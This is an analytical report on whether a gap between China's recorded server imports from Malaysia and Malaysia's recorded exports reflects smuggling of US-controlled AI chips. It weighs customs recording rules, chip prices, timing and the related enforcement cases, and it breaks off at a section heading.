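Clark and Simitian also show that the US trade deficit in laptops and tablets fell by $24 billion with China in 2025 and rose by $21 billion with South-East Asia. They link this to companies such as Dell and HP moving final assembly to the region. The true country of origin of computers was therefore changing at a time when importers also had more reason to lie about it.

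This evidence is weaker than that from Fisman and Wei's Hong Kong study because it rests on a few pairs of countries, while theirs covered 1,663 products with different tax rates. But the direction of each gap and the timing of the Chinese one fit the tariff explanation, and only an unusual change in bookkeeping would widen the gap with China while opening an opposite one with Vietnam.

### From a pattern to an amount

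The studies of Hong Kong, antiques and US tariffs all began with a reason for one side to lie that the other side did not share. The researchers could therefore predict which way the gap should go, and where or when it should be largest, before they looked at the figures. The gold study also suggested why exporters might lie, but it did not check whether the gap followed a different pattern from one that ordinary record-keeping would produce. Checking how South Africa published its gold exports would have answered that.

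A good comparison can be simple. Toys worked as the comparison for antiques, and tax-exempt goods worked for trade with Hong Kong. In each case, the comparison goods passed through the same customs agencies under the same recording rules, but there was no reason to lie about them.

Turning a gap into a quantity of smuggled goods is harder:

observed gap = gap if everyone had been honest + effect of false declarations

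Customs figures show the total gap, but not how much comes from false reporting and how much would exist anyway. Fisman and Wei didn't need to separate the two, because they asked how the gap changed with the tax rate. Epoch AI wants a dollar total for chips, so it needs to estimate the gap that would exist even with honest reporting, which can be large in either direction. In the Hong Kong study, China wrongly attributed some re-exports to Hong Kong, which raised China's import figures and hid some of the importers' evasion. When exporters are suspected of lying, re-exports can instead make smuggling look larger than it is. If the exporting country's published figures leave out re-exports, lawful shipments will look like smuggling.

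## Does the gap show smuggled AI chips?

Getting from the mirror gap that Juniewicz found to smuggled AI chips takes four premises:

1. The gap is too large for ordinary costs and delays to explain.
2. It does not come from the rules customs agencies follow when they name a trading partner.
3. The servers held controlled chips, not ordinary processors or lawful H20s.
4. The timing fits the export controls.

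Freight costs and slow deliveries clearly can't explain a gap this large. The rules for naming trading partners are a much bigger problem for the smuggling explanation, because honest traders who followed them could have produced the same gap. That uncertainty also weakens the case that the servers held banned chips.

### Why smuggled servers would appear in Chinese records

The comparison relies on importers declaring smuggled servers to Chinese customs. They had little reason to hide them, since, as Epoch AI notes, selling the chips is legal within China. Hiding them would create a new legal risk for importers in China, and US investigators could still trace the servers through the supplier.

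Whether the shipments also broke Malaysian law depends on the date. Malaysia's permit rule covers exports, trans-shipments and transits, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025), but Malaysia introduced it just after the fifteen months that Epoch's newsletter covers. Someone who sent H100s from Malaysia to China in January 2025 therefore broke no Malaysian permit rule, although a false customs declaration could still have been an offence.

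Some Chinese companies have disclosed banned chips to Chinese authorities in writing. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes filings in which Shanghai Shuoyao pledged Nvidia hardware as collateral for a bank loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The hardware included a GB300 NVL72, a two-metre rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. US law has always required a licence to ship these machines to China.

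Public institutions have also been open about buying restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

Loan filings and purchase records don't show what importers told customs when the machines arrived. Importers have some reason to be careful about what they declare, because commercial websites sell shipment records that foreign investigators can read. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, for instance, used one such site to follow a Chinese reseller's shipments to Russia. Still, it's reasonable to expect Chinese import figures to include a good share of smuggled servers, though probably not all.

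### Ordinary costs and delays

Suppose freight and insurance came to 10% of the servers' value, about twice the average for world trade. Malaysia's total would hardly change:

$0.60 billion × 1.10 = $0.66 billion

That still leaves $3.09 billion of China's $3.75 billion unexplained.

A middleman's profit could make a bigger difference. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Malaysian exporter might declare the manufacturer's price while the Chinese importer declares the resale price. Doubling Malaysia's figure and then adding 10% for freight gives $1.32 billion, just over a third of what China recorded.

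Shipping delays cannot account for the gap either. A one-month delay would move about one month's trade, or $250 million at China's average rate, into or out of the period. When trade is growing, such a delay would make the gap smaller.

The first premise therefore holds, but it only rules out causes that change the recorded value by a modest amount. A recording rule can assign any quantity of goods to the wrong country, as the South African gold figures showed.

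### Which country each agency names

The two agencies officially follow different rules. China is supposed to record imports by country of origin, and this rule already applied to the 1998 data that Fisman and Wei used in their Hong Kong study. Malaysia is supposed to record exports by last known destination, according to the Malaysian training slides for SESRIC. Four hypothetical servers show what happens if Chinese customs always applies the origin rule correctly.

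| The server's journey | Country China names | Country Malaysia names | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in Malaysia, sold directly to China | Malaysia | China | None |
| Made in Malaysia, sold through a trader in Singapore or Hong Kong | Malaysia | Singapore or Hong Kong, if the exporter knows of no later buyer | Raises it |
| Made in Taiwan, re-exported openly from Malaysia to China | Taiwan | China | Lowers it |
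| Made in Taiwan, diverted from Malaysia to China under a false destination | Taiwan | The false destination | None |

The best innocent explanation for the gap is that Malaysian-made servers are sold to China through a trading hub. Malaysia has factories that assemble servers, and Singapore and Hong Kong are two of the world's main trading hubs. If traders there sold about $210 million of Malaysian-made servers to China each month, those sales would account for the whole gap, and every customs form could be accurate.

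A sale through Hong Kong may still be illegal. A Chinese reseller called Runli Tech advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in October, according to WireScreen. The company said the servers were in Malaysia and that it planned to ship them to Hong Kong, then to Russia or elsewhere. The advertisement doesn't prove that the servers existed. But if a similar batch of Malaysian-made servers went from Hong Kong to mainland China, Malaysia could truthfully record an export to Hong Kong even though the onward sale broke US law.

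Servers made in Taiwan pose a different problem for the smuggling explanation. If smugglers diverted them through Malaysia and the importer declared their true origin, the shipments would leave no gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, said it had shipped to Malaysia a server with banned Nvidia chips that later turned up in Shanghai. If Gigabyte built that server in Taiwan and the importer declared this, China would have counted it as an import from Taiwan.

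Diverted servers could therefore produce Epoch's gap only if China recorded Malaysia as their origin. Workers in Malaysia may have done enough of the assembly to make Malaysia the true country of origin. Importers may have named Malaysia because the seller and the invoice were Malaysian, much as Chinese officers in the 1990s recorded Hong Kong as the origin of Taiwanese goods. Or someone may have lied about the origin to make the servers harder to trace.

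In *Marginalizing Europe*, a study of China's trade in computing hardware, Weber and Laha (2026) write that China sends electronics to Malaysia and Vietnam for minor processing before they go on to the United States, which helps to avoid US tariffs. That trade runs in the opposite direction to the servers Epoch counted, but it is some evidence that goods can pass through Malaysia with little work done there. A server that had only a few parts fitted in Malaysia might plausibly reach China with Malaysian papers.

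The problem mostly disappears if Juniewicz used Chinese figures by country of consignment. China would then list Malaysia whenever the last sale took place there, even if the server came from Taiwan. Diverted servers would increase the gap without anyone lying to Chinese customs. Malaysian-made servers sold through Hong Kong would no longer increase it, because China would list Hong Kong. Epoch's summary and newsletter don't specify which figures Juniewicz used, and the choice greatly affects how strongly the gap suggests smuggling.

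The second premise is plausible but unproven. If applied correctly, the official rules would produce a gap from lawful trade through hubs and hide much of the smuggling of Taiwanese servers.

### What the servers contained

Whether a shipment broke US law depends on which chips it contained, and the size of the gap does not directly show that. If all $3.75 billion of servers held H100s, even the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded would be smuggling, unless the exporters had US licences. If they all held H20s, every shipment before the April 2025 restriction could have been legal, whether or not Malaysia recorded it.

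Ordinary servers probably make up only a small part of the value. Weber and Laha list desktop computers, storage systems and mainframes alongside servers under HS code 8471.50, so a comparison based on that code would include many machines without AI chips. But the high average prices Epoch reports limit how much of the value those machines can account for.

Suppose that AI servers cost $200,000 each and ordinary ones $20,000. To bring the average down to $80,000, the bottom of Epoch's range, two-thirds of the machines would have to be ordinary. The remaining third would still account for 83% of the value:

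(⅓ × $200,000) ÷ $80,000 = 0.83

Mainframes and other expensive machines without AI chips could weaken this result, since one can cost as much as an AI server. Importers could also have declared inflated prices for ordinary servers to move money out of China. A $20,000 server declared at $100,000 would affect the average just as an AI server at that price would. But the importer would have to pay import tax on the inflated price, and nothing in Epoch's figures specifically suggests this kind of fraud.

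The H20 is harder to rule out, because the price of eight H20s falls within Epoch's range. If 17.5% of the almost $18 billion of H20s that China legally imported had come through Malaysia, they would account for the entire $3.15 billion.

But a company selling lawful H20s had no obvious reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. It could have shipped them to China openly, and Malaysia would then have recorded the exports. H20s explain why China recorded so many expensive servers, but not why Malaysia recorded so few.

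This reply works only if someone concealed the exports. If the servers went through a Hong Kong trader, and Malaysia honestly recorded them as exports to Hong Kong, H20s could account for both sides of the gap. The third premise therefore depends partly on the second.

Separate evidence shows that some controlled chips reached China during these months. Prosecutors told a US court that one scheme sent 400 A100s there between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). That is only enough for 50 servers with eight chips each, while the gap could represent 21,000 to 39,000 servers.

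C4ADS checked trade data shipment by shipment, so it didn't have to guess the chips from an average price. It identified 50 exports of restricted Nvidia GPUs that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The exports together were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4% of Epoch's gap, and only some of them went through Malaysia.

The small total is not strong evidence against large-scale smuggling, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. If a smuggler described a server as "computer equipment", the count would omit it. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low. Its work confirms that the trade exists but doesn't show whether it was near $3 billion.

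The third premise is probably true of some of the servers. The price makes it likely that these were AI servers, and the court case and the shipments C4ADS documented show that banned chips were moving at the time. None of this establishes what share of the servers held banned chips.

### Did enough servers reach Malaysia?

Smugglers could only have sent this many servers from Malaysia if the country had enough of them. The best available figures on supply come from Taiwan, which makes many of the world's AI servers. Its exports of computer systems to Malaysia jumped in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*.

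The biggest increases came in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives GPU imports of $1.12 billion for January and $2.74 billion for April. With the $1.87 billion recorded in March, the three months total $5.73 billion, almost twice the gap that Epoch found over fifteen months.

The article about April calls these goods GPUs, but the Taiwanese figures also include laptops. Laptops can't account for most of the $2.74 billion, because at $1,000 each that would be 2.7 million laptops, and Malaysia has only about 35 million people. Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia, the category that includes loose AI chips, were only $61 million in March 2025, which supports the assumption that most chips arrived inside servers.

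Malaysia's own data centres could have used all these machines. At a minimum of $200,000 per AI server, $5.73 billion would buy at most about 29,000. An eight-chip H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 29,000 of them would need about 290 megawatts before cooling. Malaysia had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2026.

Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia were much smaller at the start of Epoch's period. They totaled $402 million in March 2024, while the gap averages $210 million a month. To move that much from the beginning using Taiwanese servers, smugglers would have had to divert about half of those exports. By April 2025 they would have had to divert less than a tenth. Taiwan's exports therefore fit a gap that grew over time much better than a steady one.

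Taiwan's figures also don't solve the problem of origin. They can explain where smugglers got the servers, but those servers add to the gap only if China recorded them as Malaysian.

### Does the timing fit?

The gap dates from a period when US controls were in force, as the smuggling explanation predicts, but ordinary growth in trade could also have widened it.

Weber and Laha found that China's exports of computers to Malaysia rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, under the same HS code that Nvidia uses for its AI servers. They attribute this to Malaysia's role in processing and transshipment. Smuggling into China can't explain these exports, so a sudden rise in server trade between the two countries is not in itself suspicious.

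The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, which offers a sharper test. The gap should have shrunk soon afterwards if it consisted of lawful H20 servers, but it should have grown if it consisted of smuggled H100s and B200s, because Chinese buyers had lost their legal alternative. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China between April and July that year, and that the B200 was most in demand.

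Epoch AI's earlier model also assumes that smuggling grew during 2024, from about 18% of the year's total in the first quarter to 33% in the last. Its researchers based this pattern on Nvidia's H100 production, not on observed smuggling. Monthly figures for the customs gap could test it. Steady growth in 2024 followed by a jump in spring 2025 would be fairly strong evidence of smuggling. Without monthly figures, the gap's timing fits the controls only loosely.

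### Why the amount smuggled could be lower or higher

The value of the smuggled servers is related to the gap as follows:

value smuggled through Malaysia = gap − lawful trade in the gap + smuggled goods outside it

Lawful trade in the gap would include H20 servers and ordinary servers that Malaysian companies sold through Singapore or Hong Kong. If such sales made up a third of the gap, $2.1 billion would be left.

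Smugglers could also have kept servers out of the comparison by giving them the same false description in both countries. If a Malaysian exporter and a Chinese importer both declared an AI server as computer parts, the two records would match, and neither would count toward the server figures.

Malaysian seizures in 2026 show that smugglers use false descriptions for servers. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June customs officers found 72 server units declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another shipment of servers declared as "electric components". Both seizures came after Malaysia introduced its permit, which gave exporters a new reason to lie about the product, so false descriptions may have been less common during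 the period Epoch studied.

Some exporters didn't disguise the goods. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, followed a trail to Chengdu, in south-west China, from two consignments that a Malaysian logistics firm exported in February and March 2025. The labels read "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". A baseboard is the circuit board that holds the GPUs, so customs would normally class it as a computer part, and a comparison limited to servers would miss it even if it was labelled accurately.

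The gap would also leave out correctly declared Taiwanese servers, any that stayed in Hong Kong, which keeps its own customs records, and chips smuggled through Vietnam or India. These omissions could be large, and they could by chance offset the lawful trade included in the gap, so a true figure near $3 billion would not show that the method had worked.

### Checks that could settle the question

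Several comparisons would help separate smuggling from differences in record-keeping, and most need only published customs data. Weber and Laha used Chinese customs' public search tool to collect figures for four HS codes, including those Nvidia uses for its servers and accelerators.

| Check | If smuggling caused the gap | If record-keeping caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The years before October 2022 | Little or no gap | A similar ratio between the two records |
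| Other exporting countries | Large gaps mainly on suspected smuggling routes | Large gaps elsewhere too |
| Laptops sent from Malaysia to China | Little or no gap | A similar ratio to servers |
| Malaysia's server exports to the whole world | Too low, if exporters hid or misdescribed the servers | About right, if Malaysia listed them under other destinations |
| The months after the H20 restriction | A wider gap | No sudden change, or a narrower gap if H20s had filled it |

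The years before the controls are the most useful starting point. During Epoch's period, China recorded about 6.25 times as much trade as Malaysia did. If China had recorded $125 million in 2021 and Malaysia $20 million, the ratio would have been the same when Chinese companies could still buy A100s legally. That would strongly suggest that a recording rule explains the gap. If the two records had roughly agreed in 2021, lawful trade through hubs would remain a possible explanation, but its sudden start would need explaining.

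Laptops could serve as a comparison, as toys did in Fisman and Wei's study of antiques, since most laptops need no US licence and few exporters have a reason to hide them. If the trade records matched for laptops, general bad record-keeping would be an unlikely explanation for the sixfold difference in servers.

The comparison with other exporting countries should include Taiwan. If smugglers diverted Taiwanese servers through Malaysia and importers declared the true origin, China's recorded imports from Taiwan should exceed Taiwan's recorded exports to China. Vietnam is also worth including, because Weber and Laha consider it an even more important transshipment hub for chips than Malaysia.

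Comparing worldwide totals would have prevented the mistake over South African gold, and analysts could do the same for Malaysia. They could add up all the servers that other countries recorded as coming from Malaysia and compare the sum with Malaysia's total server exports. A large shortfall in Malaysia's total would suggest that exporters had left servers undeclared or described them as something else. If the totals agreed, Malaysia probably recorded the servers under other destinations. That would be consistent with either honest sales through Singapore or smugglers falsely declaring Singapore as the destination. Singapore's own import figures could help distinguish the two.

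Neighbouring HS codes are also worth checking. A gap of similar size in the opposite direction under 8473.30, the code for computer parts, would suggest that Malaysia had recorded the missing servers there, but it would not show whether the exporter had made an honest mistake.

Price per kilogram would separate AI servers from laptops far less clearly than the price per machine that Epoch has published. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so its chips alone are worth about $1,500 per kilogram of server weight, while a 1.5-kilogram laptop costing $1,000 comes to almost $700 per kilogram. Weight would be more useful for spotting large racks, since customs might count a 1,500-kilogram rack with 72 chips as a single machine.

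Ramli's *Pattern Recognition of Artificial Intelligence Hardware in Global Trade Data* is the closest published attempt to use weight, but it doesn't help much. Ramli compares the value of countries' chip imports with the weight of their cooling-equipment imports, on the theory that working data centres need both. He finds that South-East Asian countries import valuable chips but little cooling equipment, and attributes this to their chip-packaging factories. The study covers loose chips under heading 8542, not AI servers, and relies on a proprietary measure that outsiders can't easily check.

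Of the more decisive checks, only the price per machine and C4ADS's search of individual shipments appear to have published results. The comparisons with earlier years and with laptops would be the easiest to run, and either could considerably strengthen or weaken Epoch's evidence.

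## Seizures, prosecutions and company records on the Malaysian route

Customs officers, police and journalists have traced individual AI servers into Malaysia, and occasionally out again. Their evidence doesn't depend on national trade totals, so it can be used to test the smuggling explanation separately. Most of it comes from seizures, charges and press reports rather than convictions. The evidence that companies now under investigation brought large numbers of servers into Malaysia is fairly strong, but the evidence that those servers went on to China is much weaker.

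### The Singapore fraud case

An anonymous tip led Singapore police to raid several companies in February 2025 and charge three men over purchases of servers. A few days later, the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He did not know whether they had stayed there. He said they "may contain Nvidia chips" and that Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information.

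More charges have followed. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, three senior officers of the Aperia group of companies told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. It also alleges that Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, told Supermicro in November 2023 that the company would keep its servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

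Prosecutors need to prove that the defendants lied to the suppliers, but not that any server reached China, so even a conviction might not establish whether any did.

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial when the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Prosecutors have now charged five people and six companies, and the cases have yet to be decided.

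Unlike the earlier charges, this one alleges that Aperia sold 917 servers. If it did, it was not their end user, whatever it had told its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) places the 41 sales between May 2024 and February 2025, within the fifteen months that Epoch AI's customs comparison covers.

Police have not published the value of the servers or the type of chip inside them. If each of the 917 servers held eight H100s, they would contain about 7,300 chips and cost at least $183 million at the manufacturer's price. In April 2026, before the latest charge, Epoch AI estimated that Aperia had bought about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million and that Li Ming had bought about 5,600 worth $140 million.

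Police allege that Aperia's chief executive put about S$38 million ($29 million) of criminal proceeds into a house, which also suggests a large business. That sum would be a profit of about 12% on $250 million of servers, which is plausible for a reseller.

A Singaporean minister has said that servers went to Malaysia, so the country's part in the case is well supported. It is less clear that all 917 servers went there, because the published accounts of the November charge do not trace them beyond the two buyers. They may have reached China, but that has not been established. Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had left Malaysia, but declined to speculate about where they went.

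### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. It was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Its Malaysian arm is Speedmatrix.

The suspicion about Megaspeed rests mainly on the difference between the number of chips it imported and the number Nvidia catalogued. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites it checked.

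chips not in Nvidia's count = 136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per chip, those 50,000 chips would have cost $1.7 billion, or 54% of the mirror gap. No other case tied to Malaysia could account for as much of the gap.

But chips missing from a count aren't necessarily in China, and Epoch AI's range for the number of Megaspeed chips diverted there starts at zero. Some may have been in storage, on their way to a data centre or at a site that Nvidia did not check. Others may have been delivered after the count. Megaspeed also had hardware outside Malaysia. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that the company's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026.

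The timing also matches only partly. Epoch AI assumes that about four-fifths of the missing chips are B200s, which Nvidia began to sell in large numbers only in 2025. Many of them may therefore have arrived in Malaysia too late to leave again by June, when the customs comparison ends.

Three governments have investigated Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, then asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation. The two departments publicly confirmed the investigation on 16 November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

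Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. A year later, police concluded they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, then one of the people who controlled Megaspeed, had committed any offence. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and Singapore barred her from returning.

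Malaysian police have been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, but the home minister declined to say whether they had found evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). The Straits Times reports that a separate Malaysian inquiry in 2025, into claims that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in the country, found no evidence of illicit chip trading.

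Malaysia's trade ministry has confirmed part of the route. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports the ministry as saying that Speedmatrix rented space in Malaysian data centres and brought in its own servers and AI chips. The ministry said its visits to those data centres were routine monitoring and did not mean it had cleared the company. It is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of the chips.

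On 23 November the US Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. It cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department did not state that any diversion had occurred.

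The listing has already led a landlord to break with Speedmatrix. In early December Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the data-centre operator DayOne was moving to end a contract under which Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts of capacity. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, before cooling, that would power at most 14,400 chips. Megaspeed's other chips must be elsewhere, so inspecting this site alone could not show where they all went.

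Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement of 12 November 2026, summarised by Evertiq, the company said it had been cooperating with the American authorities and took its export-control duties seriously. It has also hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs. If the firm found all 136,000 chips, the main reason to suspect diversion would disappear.

C4ADS found that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. If investigators established that the company had a Chinese parent, unlicensed chip sales to Megaspeed could have broken US law even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

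### The Kuala Lumpur airport seizures

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a consignment in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The Straits Times gives their value as RM52.9 million. Customs said the servers had arrived by air and were due to leave for another Asian country. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reports that they had passed through the zone without the necessary permits.

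Officers found another 30 servers at the same airport on 15 October. Customs valued these at about RM49.5 million, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). They had come from one Asian country and were bound for another, but officials would not name either. Fortune reports that the airport's customs director said the shipment was believed to be linked to a syndicate behind five attempts, including the one in June.

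Customs valued the goods seized in all five cases at more than RM100 million, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026). The two server seizures alone come to RM102.4 million, so the other three cases must have been small unless the official total is very rough.

The June servers averaged about $180,000 each and the October ones about $400,000, so the two batches seem to have held different machines. The October servers may have contained newer or more chips, or the officers may have valued the two batches differently. Both figures are above the $80,000 to $150,000 per unit that Epoch reported for China's imports. This slightly strengthens the suspicion that those imports included cheaper machines, or that importers declared less than the servers were worth.

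Officers found the servers in Malaysia, which proves the Malaysian link, but China is only a possible destination. Officials have not identified the chips' manufacturer or intended buyer. Customs had called in a Malaysian company in connection with each shipment, but had made no arrests by the time it announced the October seizure.

The seized servers did not contribute to the gap that Epoch found, because they came a year or more after the period Epoch covered and never reached their destination. Even successful shipments of this kind might not have affected the figures. Malaysia was only a transit stop, so its export statistics would normally have excluded them, and a Chinese importer who correctly declared the servers' country of origin would not have listed Malaysia.

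We can infer very little from the absence of similar seizures in 2024 and early 2025. Malaysia did not require a special permit for AI chips then, so its officers had much less reason to stop a crate of servers.

### Exports that left a paper trail

C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That is roughly the price of one AI server, so the shipments were much smaller than the purchases that prosecutors allege in Singapore.

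Some of the shipments are documented as having gone through Malaysia, while the others went through Vietnam or India. They span 2023 to 2025, and only part of that period overlaps with the customs comparison. Based on its own analysis, C4ADS describes the shipments as diverted, but no court has ruled on them as a group.

In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China from their company in El Monte, California. The Straits Times reports that they allegedly used freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI, which lists the company as ALX Solutions, estimates that the shipments totaled about 1,600 H100s. At $25,000 each, those would have cost $40 million.

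In that case, the chips allegedly passed through Malaysia and reached China. But the exports started in California, so the chips would not have widened the gap if the importer listed the United States as their origin.

### A server traced from Malaysia to Shanghai

The clearest evidence of a complete journey through Malaysia to China concerns one Gigabyte system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the system was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bloomberg's reporters had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte then checked its records and found that it had shipped a system with those serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to TechSpot.

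This is stronger than most of the evidence about Malaysia because it covers both ends of the route. The manufacturer has confirmed the shipment to Malaysia, and the Chinese documents place the same hardware in Shanghai. How it got from Malaysia to Shanghai remains unknown. Gigabyte says it does not know either, and that the system should never have gone to China.

Gigabyte has not named the customer and declined to comment on whether Megaspeed was one of its customers. It requires buyers to promise in writing not to divert servers to unauthorised destinations, and said it would stop shipments immediately if it found that this customer had broken the agreement. It believes it also sent the same customer some smaller shipments later. On 30 November it said that neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

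The sale took place in 2025, but after the months that Epoch's newsletter covers. At Megaspeed's average price per chip, 72 chips would cost about $2.4 million, a tiny fraction of the gap.

More equipment may have taken the same route. Days before Bloomberg's report, Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Huang had used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to secure financing. Much of it was registered at the same Shanghai site. Gigabyte's check covers only one machine, so it does not show that the rest of the equipment came through Malaysia or that all of it contained banned chips. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

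### The Supermicro indictment

The smuggling alleged in the largest prosecution is almost as large as the gap. US prosecutors have accused several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to an intermediary, identified in the indictment only as Company-1. Prosecutors say Company-1 could not have used so many servers, and that brokers diverted most of them to China. Authorities arrested one company executive.

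According to Epoch AI's summary of the indictment, prosecutors explicitly placed only $510 million of the servers in China. These arrived in April and May 2025, just after the United States restricted the H20 and within the last three months of the customs comparison. If all of them had entered China from Malaysia and been recorded there as Malaysian goods, they would make up 16% of the gap.

Nothing in Epoch's account places Company-1 in Malaysia, so the Malaysian link is only a possibility. Epoch also thinks Company-1 is probably not Megaspeed, because press reports name different suppliers for the two. The indictment is relevant mainly because it describes smuggling in the right months and on a large enough scale. This makes it more plausible that hundreds of millions of dollars of servers could enter China in a few weeks, but it does not show where the servers came from.

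When Epoch described the case in April 2026, most of the allegations it had collected had not been proved in court. One smaller US case has firmer support from a plea deal. Epoch lists 1,776 H100s in that case as believed to have reached China, but it does not connect those chips with Malaysia either.

### How much of the gap could these cases explain?

The table compares each case with the $3.15 billion gap. Several values are estimates based on chip prices, and a large value does not mean the evidence is strong.

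| Case | Approximate value | Share of gap | Within April 2024–June 2025? | Link to Malaysia | Arrival in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia and Li Ming purchases | $390 million | 12% | Mostly | Officials say servers went there | Possible |
| Megaspeed chips missing from Nvidia's count | $1.7 billion | 54% | Partly | Speedmatrix's imports confirmed, location of missing chips unknown | Possible, under investigation |
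| Airport seizures | $25 million | 0.8% | No, 2026 | Proven | No, customs stopped them |
| C4ADS shipments | $13.4 million | 0.4% | Partly | Documented for some | Documented for Hong Kong or China |
| El Monte case | $40 million | 1.3% | Unclear | Alleged | Alleged |
| Gigabyte system | $2.4 million | 0.1% | No, late 2025 | Confirmed by Gigabyte | Reported from serial numbers |
| Supermicro servers said to be in China | $510 million | 16% | Yes | Possible | Alleged |

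The cases with the best evidence are very small compared with the gap, which averages $210 million a month. The two airport seizures together equal less than four days of it. The Gigabyte system and all of C4ADS's shipments come to about $16 million, and some of those shipments did not involve Malaysia.

The suspected amounts are much closer to the amount required for Epoch's explanation. If every server in the Singapore case and every chip missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's hardware had gone from Malaysia to China, they would account for about $2.1 billion, or two-thirds of the roughly $3 billion gap. A few companies of the size investigators are already examining would be enough to explain most of it.

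That makes the smuggling explanation more plausible, but the $2.1 billion is close to a worst case. The figure holds only if none of the missing Megaspeed chips were in storage or in Indonesia, all the goods moved before July 2025, and Chinese customs recorded them as coming from Malaysia. The country-of-origin rule makes that last condition doubtful for servers made in Taiwan or the United States.

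Malaysia's check on Speedmatrix could help with both problems. If customs finds that the company sent chips abroad, the export declarations should show when they left, how the exporter described them and which destination it named. Investigators could then look for the same machines in Chinese records and, for the first time, see whether a particular shipment contributed to the gap.

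## How $3 billion compares with other estimates of smuggling

The $3 billion Malaysian gap concerns only one route into China, so comparing it with all AI chip smuggling requires an estimate that covers every route. Epoch AI published one by Juniewicz on 29 April 2026. Juniewicz's Malaysian finding followed on 17 September, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject.

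### Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate

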